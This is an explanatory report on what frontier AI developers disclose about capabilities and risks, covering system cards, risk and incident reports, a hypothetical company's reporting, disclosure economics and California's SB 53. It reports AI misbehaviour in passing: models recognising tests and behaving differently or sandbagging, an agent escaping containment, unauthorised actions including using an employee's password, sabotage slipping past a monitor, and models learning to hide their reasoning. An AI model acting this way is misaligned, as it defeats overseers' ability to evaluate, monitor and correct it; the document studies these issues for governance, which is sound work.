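# What frontier AI companies disclose about capabilities, risks and governance, and how smaller and regionally diverse firms can take part

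## What frontier AI companies know and how others learn of it

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and Chinese ones include Alibaba and DeepSeek. Governments, researchers and customers depend on these companies for most of what they know about the models, including whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. Disclosure covers every way the companies share that knowledge, by choice or because a law requires it.

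### Why the developer holds most of the evidence

Frontier AI companies know more about their models than outsiders do, mainly because they test them. Before a release, a company's own staff decide which dangerous abilities to look for, choose or build the tests, and run them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026), the first assessment by a United Nations body of 40 scientists and other experts, found that companies design most of the safety tests of their own models. The law requires some disclosures, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

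After releasing a hosted model, the company can also see from its logs what people ask the model to do and where its safeguards failed. But developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, cannot see how those models are used on other people's machines. Developers also know what data they trained on and what safety problems came up during development. Much of this stays private, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report*, partly for sound reasons such as security and intellectual property.

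Leading companies use systems internally that are more capable than anything they sell, so outsiders who test only released products may be testing something weaker than what the companies' engineers use every day. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) collects what companies have announced or inadvertently revealed about this internal use. OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Anthropic's staff used the Mythos model widely in the later stages of its development, and the company put their average productivity gain from Mythos Preview at a factor of four.

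Rebuilding a leading model to study it is impractical, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars and developers usually don't publish how they trained it. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, found that developers released 95 notable models in 2025, 80 of them without training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models.

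Developers hold most of the evidence about their models, but that evidence may be unreliable. Models can increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. They may then behave differently during tests, so the results can mislead the developer as easily as anyone else.

### Which companies, and where

A few companies in two countries do most frontier development. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence counts 59 notable models from institutions in the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world; private companies produced 91% of the total. "Notable" is a judgement based on criteria such as record test scores, citations and number of users, so the count leaves out many ordinary models. Computing power is even more concentrated in the United States, which had 75% of the capacity of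 the 500 largest known AI clusters, against 15% in China and 10% elsewhere.

The table shows Stanford HAI's count of models by developer alongside estimates of computing power from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The count comes from a slightly earlier snapshot of about 95 models. Computing power is measured in equivalents of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

| Developer | Notable models, 2025 | Computing power in use, December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents (90% range) |
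|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) |
| Google (computing power: Google DeepMind only) | 12 | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) |
| Alibaba | 11 | no estimate |
| Anthropic | 7 | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) |
| SpaceXAI | 5 | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) |
| Meta (computing power: Meta Superintelligence Labs only) | 3 | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) |

The five American estimates add up to about 6.1 million, a little over a third of the roughly 17.1 million in the world at that time. Most AI computing power therefore probably goes to something other than frontier development, as Epoch AI also concludes. But Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of what they use.

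Revenue is even more concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue reached an annual rate of $105 billion by August 2026, according to Epoch AI. The two companies accounted for 89% of the revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups, according to an analysis by The Information, as reported by The Decoder.

A smaller firm is an AI developer with far less revenue, staff or compute than the leading companies, whether or not a law exempts it. The term "regionally diverse" applies only to a group of companies, and means that its members come from several parts of the world, not only the United States. Size and region are separate characteristics. Magic, a coding start-up in San Francisco, is small and American. LG is a very large South Korean company whose research arm produced four notable models in 2025, as many as DeepSeek.

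A company with modest revenue can still build a model that governments need to know about, as China shows. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* records that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so all six are smaller firms by that measure. Yet Z.ai, one of about six notable Chinese developers, has an open-weight model whose cyber capabilities trail the best closed models by only six or seven months. NYU CIC's *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*, a policy brief on companies' part in AI governance, argues that existing governance frameworks assume a unified "private sector" that does not exist in practice.

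### The channels

Developers report tests of a model's abilities, risks and safeguards in a public document called a system card or model card. Anthropic, for example, published detailed test results for Mythos before releasing it, including a large improvement in its ability to find and exploit security flaws. Outsiders who can use a model can repeat public tests on it, but not tests that rely on secret questions or an internal version of the model.

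A safety framework is also public, but it covers a company's conduct over time. It sets out which capabilities the company treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if they appear. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires safeguards before release once a model reaches "High" capability, and during development once it reaches "Critical". Readers can compare these promises with what they can see of the company's later conduct. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks, and no standard audit.

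In a risk report, a developer sets out its case for how likely its models are to cause severe harm, given their abilities and the safeguards around them. Anthropic wrote one on the risk of sabotage by its own models. It gave internal documents to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and answered METR's written and spoken questions. The public can judge the reasoning in such a report, but checking the facts behind it requires access like METR's. Even with that access, a reviewer can check only what the company shows them.

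Incident reports describe things that have already gone wrong and go to an authority, the people affected or the public. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped containment during a test. The Free Press Journal's *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'* reports that when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was asked whether the company had hacked other systems too, he said there could be some. The owner of a system that an agent has entered can inspect their own records, but everyone else needs the company's logs. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain independent incident databases, but an incident that stays inside a company is unlikely to reach them.

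Some information goes only to a regulator. California, for instance, requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The regulator can ask questions, as far as its powers and staff allow, but the public can't see the information and so doesn't know what to ask about. Charnock and colleagues argue for sending details that would help competitors or attackers only to the regulator, and giving everyone else a less specific version.

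Private access differs from the other channels because the outsider produces some of the evidence. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The evaluator can check claims directly, and the public learns what the evaluator is allowed to publish. But when access is voluntary, the developer can withhold it. Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, its Claude Mythos 5.1 model before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Weeks earlier, the institute had reported 19 unauthorised actions by the previous model in 10 of 122 test runs.

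The last channel is the technical briefing, spoken or written, in which a developer describes a system's capabilities, risks and safeguards to a named audience and takes questions. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the US House Homeland Security Committee in separate classified sessions, according to Anews' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026), which cites Axios. Two weeks later Anthropic held sessions for the chief information officers of federal agencies on defending their systems against attackers who use such models, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). Attendees can press for an answer, which readers of a system card cannot do, but they probably cannot check it, because most governments, even in rich countries, lack the technical staff. Nobody outside a closed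 session can compare what the company said there with what it publishes.

Companies brief some audiences far more than others. In the summer of 2026, executives of frontier companies sat at the leaders' table at the Évian summit of the G7, a group of large advanced economies (Brookings, 2026). By a United Nations count, 118 countries, most in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance.

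### From model cards to legal duties

*Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers attach a page or two to each trained model, stating its intended uses and how well it worked for different groups of people. The paper's examples were a smile detector for photographs and a classifier of abusive comments. Its authors were concerned that a model might fail some users unnoticed or be used for tasks it was not fit for. General-purpose language models needed longer documents. The system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023 also covered what a determined user could make the model do, including attempts by outside experts to misuse it.

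Next, in July 2023, seven American companies pledged to the White House that they would test their models before release and report publicly on capabilities and limits. The first safety framework appeared that September, and more followed after companies from several continents made similar commitments at Seoul in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with a framework by December 2025. Laws came later and incorporated much of the content of these commitments and frameworks. The European Union's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California's law on frontier developers in January 2026.

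### Disclosed, true and useful

Whether a company discloses something, whether what it discloses is true, and whether the information is useful to the people who receive it are separate questions that need different evidence. A long system card may not be honest, and even an honest one may leave out what its readers need to know.

Anyone can use a checklist to establish whether a published document mentions a topic, but checking whether its claims are true requires outside evidence, such as a repeated test, a log or an interview with staff. Even an accurately reported test result can mislead readers about the model. The model may have recognised the test, or the testers may have made too little effort to draw out the most it could do (known as elicitation).

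How useful information is depends on who needs it. When nearly every new model gets almost full marks on a test, a researcher learns very little from another such score, even if it is public and correct. An agency's security chief can act on the details of an attack technique, but most legislators would not understand them and need to know how bad things could get and how likely that is.

ABC Color's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad* (2026) describes a New York City Council hearing in October 2026 at which Logan Graham of Anthropic said the company publishes its estimates of how probable certain threats are. Alice Friend of Google replied that the science is not yet rigorous enough to give precise probabilities for some catastrophic risks, and Shane Cahill of Meta did not want to be imprecise. Anthropic had disclosed more, in a form legislators could use more easily.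 But if Friend is right, no one can tell whether Anthropic's estimates are correct. Friend's answer may well be more accurate, but it gave the council little to act on.

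## What a complete and honest technical briefing would contain

Legislators and regulators can question a developer better if they know what a full answer would include. Researchers have proposed several lists since 2024. Some cover who should receive which information, some cover what a company should report about the models it uses internally, and some cover how to present test results so that readers can judge them.

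### Who should receive which information

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sorts a developer's information by recipient. Only governments would get the details of development and deployment, such as the data, computing power and methods behind current and upcoming training runs. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all get information on how the developer tries to prevent harm and on risks and harms, including test results, accidents, near misses and signs of dangerous abilities. In biology, for example, only governments would see a list of the biological data in a model's training set, but all three groups would learn whether the model could help someone make a controlled pathogen.

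A developer would receive other companies' safety information only if it contributed its own. The experts would also advise governments on what to ask for. Governments would need to be able to protect the information, understand it and act on it impartially, and the paper acknowledged that building this capacity would take time and talent. The general public would not be among the recipients.

The paper acknowledges that its categories overlap. A better technique for making a model behave as intended is a safety measure that other companies should copy, but it also makes the model a better product, so the technique's inventor may want to keep it secret. The paper also leaves open when a company should report. That question has become pressing because of how long companies use models internally, sometimes with no general release planned. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*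 (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

### Models at work inside the company

Charnock and colleagues wrote 15 questions for developers about this internal use. The questions cover any model whose work shapes the company's own research or infrastructure, such as by writing training code, generating training data or testing other models. They include models also available outside the company, which earlier definitions excluded, because these models may have far more freedom and access inside it. In the table, "inference" means running a finished model, not training one.

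| Category | Questions for the developer | Risks of answering | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models relate to the public ones? How do they score on a few public tests relevant to automating AI research? What share of internal inference do they account for? Where do their abilities differ from those of public models? | Competitors learn about strategy and coming models. News that a company is shifting computing power to internal research could speed up a race. Frequent testing is a burden. | Tell regulators and auditors first and the public a little later. Publish summary figures. Share the rest under non-disclosure agreements or in confidential reports. Test at major updates or every 90 days. |
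| Usage | What tasks do the models do? How long do they run without a person steering them? What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how? | Competitors learn how the company works. Evidence of thin oversight attracts criticism. | Publish a broad description. Give details of pipelines and autonomy to trusted outsiders. |
| Safety mitigations | What safeguards are in place? How has the company stress-tested them? How do the models score on tests of misalignment and of how easily people can monitor them? | Attackers, or a misaligned model, learn how to evade the safeguards. Weak results damage the company's reputation. | Publish redacted or general accounts. Send details through the secure channels that auditors already use. |
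| Governance | Which uses does the company forbid? What rules and reporting channels do staff have? Which worrying behaviours does it watch for, and what will it do about them? How does it review its practices? Who has access? | Weak processes damage the company's reputation. Fear of disclosure may discourage self-examination. Companies may cite laxer competitors as an excuse. | Publish summaries. Give details to regulators and trusted outsiders, who can agree to keep their reviews confidential. |

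The paper recommends that a company that cannot answer everything start with four of these: the behaviours it watches for and its planned responses, how its internal models differ from public ones, its safeguards, and the share of training-pipeline changes that a human expert reviews. The last is probably the most useful to a government. That share will fall as companies automate their research, and an auditor can check it against records. It also bears directly on a serious risk, because undetected errors or sabotage in the pipeline can carry over into the next model.

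The remedies protect a company better from competitors than from embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues concede that a confidential report prevents bad publicity but doesn't protect the company from a regulator who finds its practices alarming. They did not estimate how much staff time or money the reports would take, though they expect most of it to go into setting up the first one.

They propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of internal models changes significantly. Delaney and colleagues offer a more exact trigger, based on a safety case, which is a structured argument that using the model is acceptably safe. Each developer would assess whether the model has the means, motive and opportunity to do serious harm, and whether its own staff have the means, motive and opportunity to steal or misuse a model. If any of these risks rises enough to undermine the argument,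 the developer would have 14 days to send the regulator a new one. A company that relies on its model being too weak to cause harm would therefore have to report again when the model gets stronger.

Alder is a hypothetical company, and every fact and number about it here is invented to make the questions more concrete. Its unreleased model, Alder-5, writes training code and generates training data for its successor. About 400 of Alder's 1,200 staff can use Alder-5, and the model usually works for about two hours at a time without a person steering it. Last quarter it proposed 5,000 changes to the training pipeline. Human experts reviewed 3,100 of them, or 62%, and an automated reviewer checked the rest.

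### Conditions for honesty

Alder could answer all 15 questions and still leave its readers with a false picture if it reports its evidence poorly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria, developed with advice from 23 experts, some of them at frontier companies, that readers can use to check reports of chemical and biological tests. Much of the standard applies equally well to other kinds of test. It covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer can meet it with a bad test, as long as the report lets readers see that the test is bad.

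A company should decide which tests to run, and which results would worry it, before it sees any results. Otherwise it can move the pass mark afterwards or report only the tests that went well. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers lodge their thresholds with a credible outsider in advance. In January, Alder sent its regulator a list that included 400 research-engineering tasks. Under Alder's rule, a model that solves at least half of them counts as able to do such work unsupervised. Alder must now report on everything on the list. Real companies still fall short of this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined three of the most detailed system cards from spring 2025, by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found that none specified what evidence would have overturned its conclusions.

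The same model can score much higher or lower depending on how hard testers try to draw out its abilities. Alder-5 solved 41% of the tasks with a basic setup, and 54% with better tools and five times the computing budget. Only the second score crosses the threshold. A report should therefore describe the prompts, the tools, the limits on time and computing, and the hours staff spent improving the setup. Reed and colleagues found no system card that gave all of this. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of testing practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, adds a check on whether a low score reflects low ability, since the model may have refused to answer or deliberately underperformed.

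Scores also need a margin of error. On 400 tasks, a score of 54% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49% to 59%. Alder should say that it cannot be sure the true figure is above 50%, but still apply the rule it set in January. For dangerous abilities, the best run can matter as much as the average, because a single useful answer may be enough for an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues expect both figures to be informative in most cases.

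The report should also include bad results. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured evidence about the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market, and that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars. Delaney and colleagues ask developers to present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and to set a low threshold for reporting misbehaviour. Alder uses a second AI system to monitor Alder-5's sessions and flag suspicious actions. Alder's testers made 200 attempts to get sabotage past this monitor, and 26 succeeded. In everyday use, Alder-5 also took three unauthorised actions, once using an employee's password without permission. Alder should report all three, even though none did any damage.

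Evaluation awareness can make a model look safer than it is. Alder gave Alder-5 a chance to break its rules in 1,000 test scenarios. In 300 of them the model wrote that it might be in a test, and it broke the rules in 3 (1%). In the other 700 it broke them 42 times (6%). The overall rate of 4.5% therefore probably understates how often the model would misbehave in similar situations at work. Even 6% may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Alder should publish both rates, along with this caveat.

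Changing a test can hide progress. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting, the same as the earlier o1. It used a version with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must pick out every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have been too easy to separate the two models. OpenAI had stated the format, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, so there is no sign of deceit. But OpenAI did not explain how its choice might affect the comparison, although the same system card clearly explained how it had made another biology test harder.

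Readers need to know what a company left out and why, since they cannot otherwise tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. METR, for instance, skipped some sabotage tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 and explained that the model was too weak at acting on its own to need them. If the reason is secrecy, McCaslin and colleagues want the developer to show the missing details to an independent body, which would vouch for them in the published report. METR gave a similar assurance in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the internal AI agents of four companies. It told readers that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies' redactions contained nothing important to its conclusions. Alder should say that it ran out of time to compare Alder-5 with human engineers, and when it will do so.

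Finally, companies should correct their mistakes where readers will see the corrections. Delaney and colleagues note at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained models against their own written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is doing. The incidents affected Mythos Preview and two other models. Anthropic said it did not know how far the Mythos incident had changed the way the model reasons, which helped readers judge how much weight to give that reasoning as evidence. Alder mistakenly announced that experts had reviewed 80% of last quarter's pipeline changes, because it had left out 1,125 changes that its software merged automatically. It should publish the old figure beside the correct one, 62%, and explain the difference.

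### True in every sentence, and still misleading

Suppose that Alder ignored these conditions and told a legislative committee the following:

> Alder-5 solved 41% of our research-engineering tasks, about the same as Alder-4 (39%) and below our 50% threshold. It broke the rules in only 4.5% of 1,000 behavioural tests. Our monitor caught the great majority of sabotage attempts. Human experts examined 80% of the changes in our review queue.

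Every sentence is true, but the committee would probably conclude that little had changed since Alder-4. The score Alder quotes for Alder-4 comes from a test with the better tools and the larger budget, while the one for Alder-5 comes from the basic setup. In the same setup, Alder-4 scores 39% and Alder-5 scores 54%. The 4.5% figure combines scenarios in which the model remarked on a test with those in which it did not. The "great majority" of attempts that the monitor caught is 87%. If the attempts were independent, a model that tried ten times would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once, although the monitor would almost certainly have caught other attempts by then. The review queue also leaves out the changes that Alder's software merged automatically.

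A company can mislead in this way without meaning to. In its system card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind compared the model's biology and chemistry scores only with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers saw a modest improvement. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts took a harder version of one test, so the comparison is imperfect, but it gives a much better idea of what the model could do.

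The legislators would need no technical training to ask Alder whether both models had the same tools and budget, or what the 80% is a percentage of. Alder would then have to give the missing facts, refuse in front of the committee, or lie.

### The same briefing for three audiences

An auditor needs the raw records to check both the public report and the more detailed confidential one that Charnock and colleagues recommend. The table shows how Alder might divide its material. Everything in it is invented.

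| Subject | Public document | Confidential filing to a regulator | Auditor's file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Alder-5 crossed the 50% threshold: it solved 54% of tasks (49–59%) with the best setup and 41% with the basic one. Alder-4 solved 39% with the best setup. | Alder-5 accounts for 70% of internal inference. The next large training run starts in the autumn. | The dated list from January, the prompts, the scoring code and the logs of every run |
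| Use | It writes training code and generates training data, usually for about two hours unsteered. Experts reviewed 62% of pipeline changes. | Which parts of the pipeline it works on, how the experts review changes, and what defects they found | The record of all 5,000 changes |
| Safeguards | A monitor reads every session. It missed 26 of 200 attempts at sabotage. | Which kinds of attempt succeeded, and when Alder will fix the weaknesses | Access to the model and the monitor, to repeat the attempts |
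| Behaviour | It broke the rules in 1% of scenarios when it mentioned a test and in 6% when it did not. It took three unauthorised actions in everyday use. | A dated account of each action and of Alder's response | Transcripts, logs and interviews with staff |
| Access | About a third of staff can use it. | The number of staff at each level of access, with protections against insiders in a separate annex | Access records |
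| Corrections and omissions | The earlier figure of 80% should have been 62%. Alder has not yet compared the model with human engineers. | How the counting error arose, and the plan for the comparison | Both counts and the data behind them |

The public document has less detail than the filing, but both should lead to the same conclusion. If the filing showed that Alder-5 had crossed the threshold and the public document implied that it had not, the public document would be misleading, even if Alder had good reasons for secrecy. Which details to withhold is a matter of judgement. Alder might want to keep the monitor's failure rate confidential, for example, but an attacker would learn little from the rate alone and far more from the kinds of sabotage that succeeded. The annex on insiders follows a recommendation by Delaney and colleagues, who point out that a description of how a company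 vets and watches its staff would help a dishonest employee.

Without the auditor's file, readers have only Alder's word that the other two documents are accurate. A false statement on record can hurt the company only if someone eventually learns the facts, and that may never happen if the model is used only inside the company. Charnock and colleagues therefore seem too optimistic when they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead because a written record can count against them later.

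### Trade secrets, misuse and competition

Developers object that disclosure gives away what they have paid to learn. xAI, now SpaceXAI, made this argument in court in December 2025 against a California law that requires companies to publish a summary of their training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, according to CNA's *xAI loses bid to halt California AI data disclosure law*. The judge did not decide whether the law is constitutional, as Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes, and the case has since gone to an appeals court. Because the case concerns public summaries of data, it gives little indication of how a court would treat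 confidential reports on internal models.

The objection is weak for most safety information. Alder can describe three unauthorised actions without revealing how it trained the model. Kolt and colleagues make the same point about incident reports, which can leave out the model's design, data and training methods. The objection is stronger when the same number would be useful to both governments and competitors. A government could use the share of inference that goes to internal models as a warning that AI research is speeding up, but competitors could also use it to see where the company is putting its resources. Charnock and colleagues would have the company publish a summary figure if possible and otherwise send the number only to regulators or to outsiders bound by a non-disclosure agreement.

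Published details could also help someone build a weapon or get around a safeguard, and Delaney and colleagues add that a misbehaving AI system might read them too. But a developer can usually remove the dangerous part and leave the informative part. McCaslin and colleagues show how to publish a sample question from a bioweapons test with the pathogen and laboratory steps blacked out, while still letting readers see how hard the question is. Charnock and colleagues say a company can usually describe safely how it trains a model to behave well, but should share the exact workings of its monitors only in confidence. Details shared in confidence could still leak, because the recipients' own security may be poor. Kolt and colleagues suggest sending each kind of information only to the agency that needs it, such as biological results to a biosecurity agency. These risks are good reasons to keep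 some details out of public documents, but not to withhold them from a competent regulator.

Competition is harder to deal with. A company that reports its failures may look worse than a competitor that reports nothing. Kolt and colleagues hoped companies would join a scheme to receive each other's safety information. They also proposed that each member pay a deposit and get it back gradually as it reported in good faith. Neither idea would do much to persuade a company that cares more about its reputation than what it could learn from others.

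Competing companies may also be tempted to judge themselves by each other. Charnock and colleagues worry that a developer will point to a laxer competitor to justify its own practices. Delaney and colleagues nevertheless recommend a relative standard, under which a company argues that its internal model adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI systems. This standard focuses on what the new model adds, but a dangerous model could meet it if the public systems are already dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing models only with other models can let the danger rise gradually without anyone noticing. Alder should therefore compare Alder-5 with human engineers as well as with Alder-4.

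Release schedules have left some safety teams with only days, or even hours, to consider test results. McCaslin and colleagues therefore want each report to state how long the team had.

The most serious objection is that a duty to disclose bad results gives companies a reason not to look for them. Kolt and colleagues raise this objection for safety tests, and Charnock and colleagues raise it for internal governance. Both suggest reducing the risk of reporting honestly through legal protection for what a company reports and confidential outside reviews. A list of tests fixed in advance also helps, because a company that skips one has to explain why. But the list doesn't cover dangers nobody thought to include, and the people most likely to think of them work for the company.

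## Why voluntary disclosure leaves gaps, and what the law requires

If a duty to publish bad results discourages companies from looking for them, that may be a reason to leave disclosure to the market. Economists have found that whether firms voluntarily reveal what they know depends mainly on how much disclosure costs them and whether their audience can check what they say.

### When silence is bad news

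In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that firms may disclose everything even when no law requires it. In their models, a firm knows its own quality and can prove it at no cost. It may stay silent, but it cannot lie, because its audience can check any claim. The audience also knows that the firm has the information.

Suppose the quality of firms is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and customers and investors value each firm at what they believe its quality to be. If no firm discloses anything, they value every firm at the average, 0.5, so any firm better than that gains by proving its quality. Once those firms have disclosed, customers and investors know that the silent ones lie between 0 and 0.5 and value them at 0.25, so firms between 0.25 and 0.5 now gain by disclosing too. That lowers the value of a silent firm to 0.125, and the process, which economists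 call unravelling, repeats until customers and investors take silence as a sign of the worst possible quality. Every firm then discloses except perhaps the very worst, which has nothing to gain.

### How costs keep firms quiet

Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 each added a cost of disclosure. In Verrecchia's version, the cost comes from competitors, who can use what the firm reveals. AI developers have a similar fear about their trade secrets. Staff time and testing fees have the same effect.

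Let the cost be c, measured on the same scale as quality and less than one half. A firm of quality q that discloses ends up with q − c. Firms below some cut-off t stay silent, and the audience values each of them at the average of that group, t/2. A firm exactly at the cut-off does equally well either way:

t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

If the disclosure cost c is 0.1, firms worth less than 0.2 stay silent and the audience values them at 0.1. If c is 0.3, firms worth less than 0.6 stay silent and the audience values them at 0.3. If c reaches 0.5, even the best firm gains nothing by disclosing.

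The cost of disclosure matters relative to what the firm stands to gain. Suppose that a thorough report costs $3 million. For a firm that could be worth up to $10 million, depending on its quality, c is 0.3, and silence would show only that the firm is not among the best 40%. For a firm that could be worth up to $1 billion, c is 0.003, and silence would put its quality below 0.006, in the bottom 0.6%. An audience that overlooked this difference would judge many decent small firms far too harshly.

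The model alone does not justify compulsory disclosure. The average value of all firms is 0.5 whether or not they disclose, so disclosure only moves value from worse firms to better ones, and the money spent on it is lost. With c at 0.1, four firms in five pay the cost, and the average loss across all firms is 0.08. The case for a legal duty rests on how AI companies differ from the firms in the model.

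### Where AI differs from the model

Outsiders can't easily check an AI company's claims, because the company holds most of the evidence. A careless company can therefore make the same reassuring statement as a careful one, and the careful one has no easy way to prove the difference. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of OpenAI's proposals for federal law, Khan (2026) notes that comparable reports and audits depend on methods that do not exist yet. Ordering companies to publish more would not solve this problem by itself.

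The harm also falls on people other than the customer. A bank buying a coding model wants good code, and will pay little extra for a model that is less likely to help a stranger make a pathogen. If customers and investors give safety only a quarter of the weight assumed in the disclosure model, the cut-off rises from 2c to 8c. At a cost of 0.1, every firm below 0.8 then stays silent, instead of only those below 0.2. Some dangerous abilities even attract customers. For example, a model that finds security flaws is useful to the people who have to fix them.

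Finally, outsiders often do not know what a company knows. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this is enough to stop unravelling even when disclosure is free. Suppose a quarter of firms never measured their quality, and outsiders cannot tell which. Firms that measured it and scored below one third can stay silent and pass for firms that never measured it. A law can reduce this problem by setting the list of tests in advance.

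The law can also punish false statements or have outsiders check them. The laws that now apply to frontier developers use these remedies to very different degrees.

### California's two tiers

California's legislature declared in the opening findings of SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It follows an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), prepared for Newsom, called "trust but verify".

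California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, so the research arm of a conglomerate like LG would qualify if it trained such a model, however little it earned itself. An earlier draft set the revenue threshold at $100 million, a figure the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had added to spare start-ups.

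| Duty under SB 53 | Who must do it | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework on ten subjects, follow it and review it yearly | Large developers | Public |
| Publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days | Large developers | Public |
| Publish basic facts with each new model: release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a means of contact | All frontier developers | Public |
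| Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played | Large developers | Public |
| Send summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Large developers | Office of Emergency Services |
| Report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services |
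| Report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | – |
| Make no such statement about compliance with the company's own framework | Large developers | – |
| Do not silence or punish safety staff who report dangers | All frontier developers | – |
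| Run an anonymous internal channel for those staff, with monthly updates | Large developers | Officers and directors, each quarter |

Published summaries of the act often assign duties to all frontier developers that apply only to large ones. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) makes this mistake about providing an internal whistleblower channel, and Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* makes it about publishing the results of risk assessments.

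A company with revenue of $400 million can release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations without telling the public anything about whether the model is dangerous. The legislature deliberately allowed this to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but it acknowledged that these companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation might then be needed.

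Smaller frontier developers cannot be fined even if they breach the duties that do apply to them. Only large developers face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. Employees who suffer retaliation, however, can sue a frontier developer of any size.

Large developers mostly decide for themselves what to disclose. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill, the law sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. A large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise little and word its promises loosely. When it changes the framework, it must justify the change, but the law does not require it to list what is different.

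Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the full version for five years. Material that goes only to the state is exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised yearly report on incidents, but the act does not require a similar report on the summaries of internal use.

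Under SB 53, a company must publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to others. If the model stays inside the company, the public learns only what the company's framework says in general about managing the risks of internal use, while the Office of Emergency Services gets a summary. The law does not expressly give that office the power to question the company or inspect its records.

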